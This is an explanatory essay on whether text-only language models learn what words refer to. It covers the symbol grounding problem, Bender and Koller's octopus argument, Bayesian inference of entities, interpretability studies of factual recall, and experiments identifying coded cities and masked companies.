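# Whether language models learn real-world referents from text alone

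## What would it mean for a text-only model to learn a referent?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Companies train the large ones on a substantial share of what people have written on the internet, where the names of countries, cities and institutions appear often. A model trained only on text receives strings such as "Portugal" and "Lisbon" in many arrangements, but not the places themselves. Researchers in computer science, linguistics and philosophy disagree about whether these arrangements are enough for the model to learn what the strings stand for.

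The *referent* of a word or phrase is the thing in the world it stands for. "Portugal" and "Spain's western neighbour" both refer to the same country. In *Language Writ Large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2024) distinguishes content words such as "cat", whose referents one can point to, from function words such as "if", which have a grammatical use but no referent. He estimates that content words make up at least 95% of the vocabulary. Among them, country names are a convenient test case because people mostly agree on what they stand for and an atlas supplies facts to check a model against.

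*Form* is the observable side of language, meaning which characters or words occur and in what order. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) counts marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth or hands as form. A text-only model receives only form.

### How a language model turns text into numbers

Before training starts, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The training task is *next-token prediction*. Given "The cat is on the", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that govern its calculations) so that the token that actually came next, perhaps "mat", gets a higher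 probability in that context. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The parameters start out random, and it takes billions of these small adjustments before the model writes fluently. Each adjustment depends on comparing predicted tokens with actual tokens, and no real cat or mat is involved.

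The model represents each token as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. This approach builds on a proposal from the 1950s by the linguist Zellig Harris that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Programs such as Word2Vec (2013) put the proposal into practice. They learn one fixed list of numbers per word, a *static word embedding*, from *co-occurrence statistics*, which measure how often words appear near one another. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Some relations between words can also be expressed as arithmetic. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The weakness of static embeddings is that "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

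Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which start with an embedding for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. At each layer, self-attention mixes in information from other tokens in the sequence, so the numbers for "bank" depend on the sentence around it. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*.

Researchers often use a *linear probe* to find out what a hidden state contains. Without changing the model, they collect the hidden state *h* for each of, say, a hundred country names and fit a formula of the form latitude ≈ *w*·*h* + *b*, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant. They then test the formula on countries left out of the fitting. The usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations from the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does only as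 well as always guessing the mean latitude scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The latitudes used for the fitting come from an atlas, so the probe has a source of information about the world that the model lacks.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The best-known statement of the difficulty, Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), long predates these systems. Harnad asks readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of unfamiliar characters leads to more unfamiliar characters, which he calls a merry-go-round. He considers this task difficult, though code-breakers manage something like it with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He considers it impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and he thinks this version is closer to the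 situation of a computer that only manipulates symbols. The *symbol grounding problem* is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols, so that the meaning belongs to the system and doesn't depend on the people who read its output.

Harnad's example uses a dictionary, which is a small and unusual kind of text, but he claims in a footnote that the task would be just as impossible for a learner with all of Chinese-language literature. He offers no proof, and the example relies on readers imagining themselves reading the text. It is therefore weak evidence about what a statistical learner might extract from trillions of tokens, which no human reader has tried to do.

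Harnad's solution was to ground some words through the senses and define the others in terms of them. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time they see one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the same point about the whole dictionary. The regress of definitions stops once enough of the defining words get their meaning from elsewhere, and how many are enough is a mathematical question. An *anchor* is a single known link between a word and something outside text, such as one labelled photograph. Text-only models have none, and in 2024 Harnad accordingly made the same objection to ChatGPT that he had made to symbol systems in 1990, writing that it lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that connects words to their referents.

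*Grounding* here means whatever connects symbols to things outside the system of symbols. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) observe in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that language technology researchers use the word for any link between text and other data, such as a database or an image, while cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two speakers establish what they both take for granted. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses and argue that only one, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about, answers Harnad's problem. They also use this distinction against Harnad, because tying the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects one representation to another, and the image then needs its own connection to dogs. Harnad's 1990 paper has a reply to this, since it describes the connection as causal.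 Horses cast shapes on the retina, and a history of dealing with horses changes the learner. But if causal history connects representations to things, the senses may be only one source of that history, and it is an open question whether writing is another.

### One coded passage, three questions

Suppose an editor replaces a country's name with the code X17 throughout a news report, which then reads: "The cabinet of X17 met in the capital, near the mouth of the Tagus, to discuss the summer's forest fires. The president then flew to Madrid for talks with X17's only neighbour on land." Readers who know some geography will say that X17 is Portugal. Someone who asks whether a language model can do as well could mean at least three different things.

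*Identification* is singling out which entity, among those a model already represents, a text is about. It is easy to test by asking the model to name the country described in each of many passages, covering many countries, and comparing its accuracy with chance, which is half a percent for 200 equally common countries. A model passes if references to the Tagus, Madrid and a single land neighbour lead it to what it has learned about Portugal from other texts. This is the difficult version of the dictionary task, not the impossible one, because the model resembles a code-breaker fitting an unknown symbol into a language already in use. It also requires much less than what Harnad means by "identify", which is correctly naming things that appear before the senses, such as calling a horse a horse and not a mule. A model that answers "Portugal" has exchanged one string for another, so a sceptic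 can accept that all its answers are correct without conceding that it has learned anything about the country itself.

A model has learned *world structure* if its internal numbers mirror the relations among real things, such as distances, borders and dates, whatever those things are called. A researcher would test whether a probe can predict a latitude of roughly 39° north from the hidden state at "X17", or whether the numbers for Portugal are closer to those for Spain than to those for Finland.

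A system can do well at one of these and fail the other. A short script that prints "Portugal" whenever it finds "mouth of the Tagus", and "Norway" whenever it finds "Oslo", will identify a fair number of countries, though it contains no geography. Conversely, suppose the editor replaces every country's name in an entire library with a code, deletes all other place names, and keeps only the information about which codes trade, share rivers and go to war with each other. A model trained on that library might well arrange the codes in the right pattern, with X17 beside X4 and far from X90. It would still fail the identification test, because it would never have learned the name "Portugal" and so couldn't match it to X17.

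*Reference* is the relation by which a word stands for its referent, whether or not the speaker can pick the referent out. "X17" stands for Portugal in the news report because the editor used the code for Portugal. A reader who has never heard of the Tagus and can't say which country X17 is can still tell a friend that X17's president went to Madrid, and his remark is true or false depending on what the president of Portugal did. At least on theories that let speakers borrow a name's reference from other people, he has referred to Portugal without identifying it. Conversely, the script gets the answer right by printing a word that English speakers use for Portugal, but few people would say that the script itself refers to anything.

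Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a map of Paris and the word "Paris" both refer to the city. They and Harnad ask whether a model's internal states are about the world by themselves, or only because people interpret the output. No accuracy score settles that question, though a probe with an R² of 0.9 would be good evidence that the model's internal states capture some of the world's structure.

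Some arguments concern something more demanding than any of the three. Bender and Koller, whose thought experiment about an octopus on a telegraph cable has shaped much of the debate, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to achieve by it. By that definition, a model could name X17 and place it on a map, and still not have learned what the news report means. Understanding and consciousness are further questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly set understanding aside, and showing that a model learns referents would not show that it understands.

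### What "text alone" leaves out

A model learns from "text alone" if text is its only source of information. It gets no pictures, sound or sensor readings, and it cannot act in the world. The text can still describe such things, as in a table that lists Lisbon at 38.7° north or a description of the view from the city's castle. The writers' observations can therefore reach the model through what they wrote.

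A text-only model must also have no access to tools. If it can consult a search engine or a mapping service while it answers, a correct answer may come entirely from records that other people keep up to date, rather than from what the model learned from its training text.

The strict condition also excludes human feedback, though less obviously, so a chat system trained without images can still fail to meet it. Developers of chat systems usually follow next-token prediction with a second stage of training, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. As Millière and Buckner describe it, people rank several of the model's answers by qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further training of the language model. If the raters mark down an answer that puts Lisbon on the wrong river, a judgement about the actual city has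 affected the model by a route other than text prediction. Much of Coelho Mollo and Millière's case that some language models do connect with the world rests on this kind of training.

Researchers disagree about how much images would add. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. This model would have far more information about the world than one trained on text, but its data would still come only from other people's encounters with the world. They conclude that the two models differ in degree. Even that difference is enough to spoil an experiment on what models learn from text, because a model trained on images could learn where Lisbon is from a labelled map.

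Most of the well-known current systems did not train on text alone. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did, but GPT-4 also trained on images. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists written materials, images containing text (a labelled map would count), and material drawn from audiovisual content. The evidence on other companies is thinner. Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's product page that compares several models, describes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as accepting images and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as improved in visual reasoning. These abilities imply some training on images, but not how much or at what stage.

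If GPT-6 Astra draws a good map of Europe, nobody can tell from the drawing whether it learned the layout from sentences or from maps. This is why much of the evidence on text alone comes from older language models and static word embeddings, whose training data researchers can often inspect. These older systems are also much weaker, so their successes are stronger evidence than their failures. If a simple word embedding contains the layout of Europe, the text it was computed from must have contained it too, and a stronger learner could presumably find it there. But if the embedding lacks the layout, a better model might still have found it in the same text.

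## Why do some researchers say text cannot reveal what words refer to?

A simple learner can recover the layout of Europe from text, so a better learner with more text might also find out what the names on the map stand for. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that no learner could do this from text alone, however clever it was and however much text it had. The blog post *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a Twitter discussion in 2018. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she kept having the same argument with people who believed language models understood language, and that Koller suggested a peer-reviewed paper to end it. The dispute continued after the paper was published.

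### The argument, premise by premise

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to evoke. Understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. A second relation, *C*, pairs each expression with its *standing meaning*, the part of its meaning that stays the same whenever people use it. A speaker who wants the window open chooses a sentence whose standing meaning suits that purpose, and the listener works out the purpose from the sentence and from what she knows about the speaker and the room. She may have to add a lot to the standing meaning. If a photographer asks her to "do a Napoleon", she has to supply the hand inside a coat flap herself, because the standing meaning of the name doesn't include it.

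Referents come in through *C*. Bender and Koller require a standing meaning to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. Nobody can test "Lisbon lies on the Tagus" without knowing which city and which river the names stand for. The argument then has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
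3. Data that contain only form do not carry enough signal to learn that relation.

It follows that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Some philosophers reject the definition of meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, because they think a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words. But the definition is hard to dispute for referents, since a referent such as Portugal is outside language. A text-only model gets only text by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that text contains too little signal for a model to learn that relation. Bender and Koller support this claim mainly with thought experiments.

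### An octopus, some Java code and a library

In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. A is satisfied because she assumes that a person meant it. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, but the octopus has no idea what she is asking.

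Bender and Koller expected a system that had learned only form to fail in such an emergency. When they gave the bear example to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" This part of their case is weaker now. *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, the 2023 slides for a University of Washington course that covered the paper, includes a question from a student who pointed out that GPT-4 handles the example better. GPT-4 also trained on images, but it probably does better because people have written a lot about bears, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' messages to learn from. Bender and Koller reply that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. That is true of a lookup table, but a learner that generalises doesn't need to store every pair.

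Another failure in the story concerns referents more directly. The octopus could not pick out the coconut from a row of physical objects, even if it gave better advice about bears.

Bender and Koller's Java example removes the need for resourcefulness in a crisis. They take the meaning of a program in Java, a programming language, to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. A program that adds one to a number, for example, means the function that turns 4 into 5. They imagine training any language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agree that this test is absurdly unfair, and argue that it is unfair because the training data leave out what the code makes a machine do.

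Programmers do write down some of what their code does, however. Public code contains unit tests, which are lines stating, for instance, that add(2, 3) should equal 5. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but they say its developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests. It isn't obvious why. A model that predicts the next token has to predict the 5, and it will do this more reliably if its calculations amount to addition. The same string can be form and also a record of what a program does. (William Merrill and colleagues have since studied mathematically what such assertions can reveal.)

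A related case is closer to the question about countries and cities. A model trains on English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. It has seen many dogs and read about them, but nothing in its training links the word "dog" to the animals in the photographs. Anders Søgaard has replied that the model's representations of text and images may be similar enough in structure to be matched without such a link.

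In a 2023 blog post, Bender asked readers to imagine themselves in a position like the octopus's. They have unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, with nobody to talk to and access to all the books except those with illustrations or any writing that isn't Thai. Could they learn to understand written Thai? They might look for a book whose format shows that it is a translation of something familiar. Bender answers that such strategies bring in knowledge from outside the Thai text, which helps to explain why some people feel sure they would succeed. This also makes the case weak evidence about language models, which, unlike the reader or Harnad's code-breaker, start with no first language and no experience of the world.

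Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months failed to pick up a word from a speaker behind a screen, but did pick it up from a speaker who was attending to the same thing as they were. This is good evidence against the idea that children learn a language just by listening, and so against defenses of language models that rely on it. But these studies are about what children need, and don't measure how much information a trillion words contain.

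### Form is not meaning, but it may be evidence

Bender and Koller vary the strength of their claim about how much signal text provides for learning meaning. They write that form alone gives insufficient signal, but also that English sentences contain no information at all about which things a speaker might be referring to, for a system that hasn't already learned what English expressions mean. Elsewhere they allow that models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. If text contained no information about referents, models couldn't learn them from text alone, but the fact that form is not meaning doesn't show that text contains none.

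Text carries information about the world because what people write depends on the world. People write that Lisbon lies on the Tagus because it does, and if the river ran elsewhere, most of them would write something else. Tree rings record past weather in a similar way, since in dry country they tend to be wider after wet years. A corpus shows how often each expression occurs and what comes before and after it, and these depend on what people intended and what they were writing about. This is easy to miss when meaning is treated as a set of pairs of expressions and intents, because nobody could work out the intents from a list of expressions alone.

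Suppose a learner who has never seen a town's river wants to know whether it floods often or hardly ever. People mention floods in 0.5% of their sentences about flood-prone towns and 0.1% of their sentences about other towns. The learner reads 1,000 sentences about this town, and 5 of them mention floods. If the sentences are independent, the evidence favours frequent floods by a factor of (0.005/0.001)⁵ × (0.995/0.999)⁹⁹⁵, or about 58.

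*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applies this idea to writers. In its simplified picture, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention from them, and produces an utterance. A language model trains only on the utterances. Because the writer's beliefs affect which utterances occur together, a model that represents those beliefs can predict text better.

Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each document had a single author and contained ten propositions, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these documents and fitted a linear probe to its internal state at the fifth token. The probe identified the author's type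 in 98% of new documents, compared with about a third for guessing. He then started the network in the average state for documents by A-type authors, and 89% of the propositions it generated were ones that those authors believe.

So prediction alone can lead a network to represent a hidden cause of text that nobody labelled for it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a network can learn what words refer to. Its propositions were about animals such as cats and elephants, but nonsense words would have given the same result, because the network only had to tell apart groups of strings that tend to occur together. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer partial representations of what writers believe, want and intend.

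### A learner that has never heard of people

The learner in the flood example started with the idea of towns, rivers and people who write about them, the meaning of "flood", and how often people mention floods. Someone who had never heard of trees or weather could measure every ring in the stump without suspecting rain. A text-only model starts with random parameters and a stream of tokens, with no indication that anyone wrote them. It has no obvious reason to arrive at the explanation that people live in a world and describe it. That explanation requires minds, societies and reasons for writing, which makes it far more complex than a table of which words tend to follow which.

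Sentences about a rock depend on the rock, but also on what the writer noticed, believed and wanted the reader to think. Views of the rock from several sides fit together because it has a shape, and a solid object explains them without any assumption about minds. This difference matters because defenders of text sometimes compare a language model to one that learns to predict video. Few people would be surprised if the video model discovered chairs and trees behind the patches of colour, but a language model would have to account for the writers as well as the objects.

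Still, the simplest explanation isn't always the best, because an explanation also has to predict the text. One way to compare explanations is to add the number of bits needed to describe each one to the number needed to record the text using its predictions, and prefer the lower total. Suppose an explanation that includes a world takes a billion more bits to describe than the table of words, but saves a hundredth of a bit per token (both figures are invented). Over 10 billion tokens it saves only 100 million bits, so the table is better. Over a trillion tokens it saves 10 billion bits, so the explanation that includes a world is better. The amount of text therefore matters a great deal to the reply that text is evidence, although Bender and Koller hold that the amount of form is irrelevant to their principle.

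The explanation that training favours may still not be the true one, since a patchwork of local regularities might predict nearly as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But the street map that researchers reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers, and performance collapsed when they introduced valid but unlikely detours. In the same study, a model trained on random games of Othello passed tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed them. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that random play covers more of the possible positions, and people's writing, like championship play, covers only part of what is possible.

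I think the fair conclusion is narrower than either side's slogan.

Text carries information about the things people write about, so the premise that form gives no signal is false as a general claim. Thought experiments can't establish whether a particular learner decodes that information, or whether decoding it would be enough for the learner to work out which thing each name refers to.

### The 2022 survey and Bender's position since

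In the summer of 2022, researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, surveyed their own community on 30 potentially controversial positions. According to van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the respondents thought that text-only training could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language. This does not show how many thought models could learn referents, because someone might credit a model with some understanding while denying that its words refer to anything. The word "could" also includes models that nobody had built, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as non-trivial. The survey took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so it is a poor guide to what the field thinks now.

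In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) repeats that language models such as GPT-3 receive only form as input, and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. The 2025 version of the lecture has the same slide. In both versions, she also says that "the meaning is not in the text", and she applies this to human readers as well. In her example, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks B whether it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B objects that he didn't say that. Readers and listeners use common sense and a model of the other person's mind to infer intent from words. Someone who thinks text can reveal what words refer to could accept all of this and still ask how much of that common sense a learner could pick up from other texts.

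The argument applies only to systems that receive nothing but form. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction. Van Duijn and colleagues add the case of AI agents, language models that can take actions such as running code. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on the words "file" and "delete" that the octopus never had. But most of this feedback reaches the model as text, and van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether it changes how the model represents word meanings.

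## How can a model work out which country or institution a text is about?

A news report may name its country in the headline and afterwards mention only "the government" and "the capital", but what comes next still depends on the country. If the report is about Japan, the next sum of money is probably in yen, and the next minister it quotes probably has a Japanese name. The country is a *hidden variable* that influences the words whether or not they include its name, much as the author's type did in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia. A model that works out the country from the clues will predict the next token better than one that doesn't, so next-token training rewards working out the country even though nobody labels the passages.

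### Three clues and three countries

Bayes' rule gives the weight that each clue should have:

P(entity | context) ∝ P(entity) × P(context | entity)

The left side is the probability that a passage is about a particular entity, given the words in it. P(entity) is the *prior*, or how likely that entity was before anyone read the passage. P(context | entity) is how likely a passage about that entity would be to contain these words. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each product must be divided by the total for all entities to make the probabilities add up to 1.

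Suppose a passage is equally likely, before we read it, to be about Japan, South Korea or Sweden, and it mentions a monarchy, near-zero interest rates and large car exports. The invented figures below give the chance that a passage of this kind about each country would include each clue. South Korea's figure for monarchy is low because the country is a republic, but not zero because a writer might mention its old dynasties.

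| Country | Monarchy | Near-zero interest rates | Large car exports | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 78% |
| South Korea | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.012 | 2% |
| Sweden | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.108 | 20% |

Japan is much more likely than Sweden or South Korea because it is the only one that fits all the clues. No single clue would be enough, since Sweden fits the monarchy just as well, South Korea fits the car exports just as well, and the interest rates favour Japan by only two to one.

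If the next token names the country's currency, a model that ignored the clues would give a probability of one third each to the yen, the won and the krona, and its average error, measured as −log₂ *p*, would be 1.58 bits. A model that used the clues would average about 0.86 bits on passages like this one. That is a large reduction for one token, and training pushes the parameters towards whatever calculation achieves it.

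Real clues overlap more than these do. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for any given country, one clue makes the others neither more nor less likely. If the passage mentions a monarch and then a royal palace, counting the palace as a separate clue with the same figures as the monarch would cut South Korea from 2% to about 0.1%, even though the palace adds little new evidence. A good predictor has to learn which clues tend to occur together. The starting probabilities can also differ by source. If the passage came from a Swedish newspaper and Sweden therefore started out five times as likely as either of the others, the same clues would put Sweden at 55% and Japan at 44%.

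Bayes' rule describes an ideal predictor. A neural network might approximate it with very different calculations from those in the table, or it might fail to. There is some evidence from real text that prediction makes networks track hidden variables. Andreas recounts an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One number in its hidden state tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. That number predicted whether the star rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, although the network was not trained on the ratings. Fixing it at its highest or lowest value also controlled whether the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews. But a reviewer's verdict is easy to infer, because it has only two values and much of a review bears on it. There are about 200 countries, and a passage may contain only a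 few clues to which one it is about.

### From pieces of a name to an entity

Many of the clues are names, and the model often receives a name in pieces. For example, it can receive the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which has anything to do with sprinting. The model has to combine these pieces before it can use what it learned about Mennea.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama2-7B, a text-only model from Meta, combines the pieces of a word. They used *activation patching*, which means running a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copying some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and checking what changes. Llama2-7B combines the pieces of English words very early, at Layer 1. Self-attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, through intermediate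 pieces if necessary. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part that processes each token's numbers separately) then combines the signal with the last piece's embedding. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, though some models took as many as ten layers to complete them.

The model must also retrieve facts about the thing named. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models trained on text alone. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the model should produce "Apple". In the early layers, the MLPs add information about Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In the upper layers, self-attention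 uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the name's hidden state. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

When the researchers prevented the last position in the prompt from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. They also converted the hidden state for each name into its 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers, close to half of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the person or thing named, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's starting embeddings in GPT-2.

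This measure is generous. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The list points to the right region but doesn't show that the model had identified the right country. Geva and colleagues also examined only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results describe how recall works when it succeeds.

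A later paper, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the hidden state at the last token of a name doesn't generally store the whole name. "France", which is a single token, is much easier to recover than "Mandelbrot" is from the hidden state at its final "t". This doesn't necessarily contradict Geva and colleagues, because a hidden state could contain a good deal about a mathematician without containing the spelling of his name. But it is a reason not to treat the last token's hidden state as a complete record of the entity. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLPs play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, while attention matters more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

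"Georgia" can mean a country or an American state, while "Holland" and "the Netherlands" often mean the same country. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states for mentions of the same entity cluster together and stay apart from those for other entities. The hidden states did both effectively in the five language models they examined. These models process text from left to right, so in "Georgia's parliament met in Tbilisi" they reach "Georgia" before the word that shows which Georgia it is. Sakata and colleagues therefore gave the model each sentence twice and used the hidden state at the mention in the second copy, after the model had processed the whole sentence.

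### An unnamed state between Dallas and Austin

A text can also refer to an entity without naming it. For example, "the state containing Dallas" refers to Texas. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

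In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of a language model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million *features*, units that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. They then traced how the features influenced each other. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to "Austin" operated alongside these two steps.

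An approximate copy may work differently from the original, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude represented the unnamed state before answering, since changing only the state changed the capital to match.

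The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. It is also unclear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had trained on images. That matters less here than in other experiments, because this one examines how the model combined facts about Texas, regardless of where it learned them.

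The same researchers found that a model can recognise an entity without having the relevant fact about it. Claude declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it didn't recognise the name. When they artificially activated features that normally respond to familiar people and topics, it named a seemingly random sport. Claude made a similar error without any interference when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that he didn't write, and some of the features for familiar names were weakly active. A model may therefore identify the right person and still give a false answer, which would count as a failure to identify him on a test that only checks facts.

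### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could connect a meaningless label to a city that its earlier training texts called by another name. The researchers gave codes such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and then *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, training it further on a small, specialised set of texts.

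The set contained 25,225 short questions and answers about distances and compass directions. Most compared a coded city with a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't infer the location from a nearby city. Some compared the coded cities with each other. The researchers made each distance up to 200 kilometres longer or shorter at random, so the answers wouldn't exactly match figures the model might have memorised. None of the examples gave a coded city's name or country.

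The researchers fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models in this way, each with different codes and phrasings. For faraway cities that weren't in the fine-tuning set, the predicted distances were off by an average of 283 kilometres. The models named the coded city correctly 56% of the time on average. They also gave 57% probability to a dish from the right country when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Fine-tuning had included no questions about names or food, so the models must have connected the codes with things they learned earlier.

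GPT-3.5 accepts only text, although OpenAI also tuned it with human feedback. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, was better at naming the cities and reduced the distance error to about 180 kilometres.

When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it did no better than the baseline at answering questions about the cities. They didn't let it write out its reasoning, and they didn't try to optimise the prompts, so this is weak evidence about what models can do with a list of distances. But the result makes it less likely that the fine-tuned models were recalling individual distances and working out the locations only when asked a question. The models had probably worked out the locations during fine-tuning.

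The models were far from ideal Bayesians. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 took it for Istanbul, about 350 kilometres away, even when the researchers also supplied distances to nearby places in Turkey. The random errors largely cancel out over the 500 known cities in each comparison set, so an ideal reasoner could locate the hidden city to within something like 10 kilometres. The models could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as close together as Ankara and Istanbul. The problem was apparently a strong prior for famous cities, which is why the researchers chose five famous ones for the main experiment. The 56% figure would probably have been much lower for a random sample of cities.

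The experiment also depends on names the model had before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 had already learned from ordinary text that there is a city called Paris, roughly how far it is from other cities, and what people eat there. The prompt specified that the codes stood for real cities. Like Harnad's code-breaker, the model only had to match a new label to something it already represented. This is a fairly pure case of identification, and it provides little evidence about whether a learner that starts with no names could work out what "Paris" stands for.

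*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes the coded-city result as *induction*, which means inferring a common pattern from many observations. It puts in the same class a finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe behaviour they were fine-tuned to display. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of models that learned to make risky choices and then described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* itself studies a different kind of inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain new observations. Naming the coded city seems to involve both kinds, since the model has to infer a location from the distances and use its earlier knowledge to recognise that location as Paris. These later papers make the city result look less peculiar to geography. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its score is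 a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

### Taking the names out of real documents

Real passages contain richer clues than lists of distances. Finance researchers have reason to test whether a model can identify a company from a passage with its name removed. If they ask a model to forecast a company's results from an old document, it may identify the company and draw on training data about what happened next.

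In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o on masked transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results with investors. The model, which was trained on images as well as text, correctly named the company in more than 85% of the calls by each of seven large technology companies, and in all of those by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

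In one example, masking had replaced the names, numbers, places and dates in a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, but the text still mentioned a retail division, wholesale backlogs, design centers and a recent change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly gave Ethan Allen's stock ticker and the first quarter of 2018. A person who followed the industry might have done the same, since design centers suggest furniture and a major American tax reform had just taken effect.

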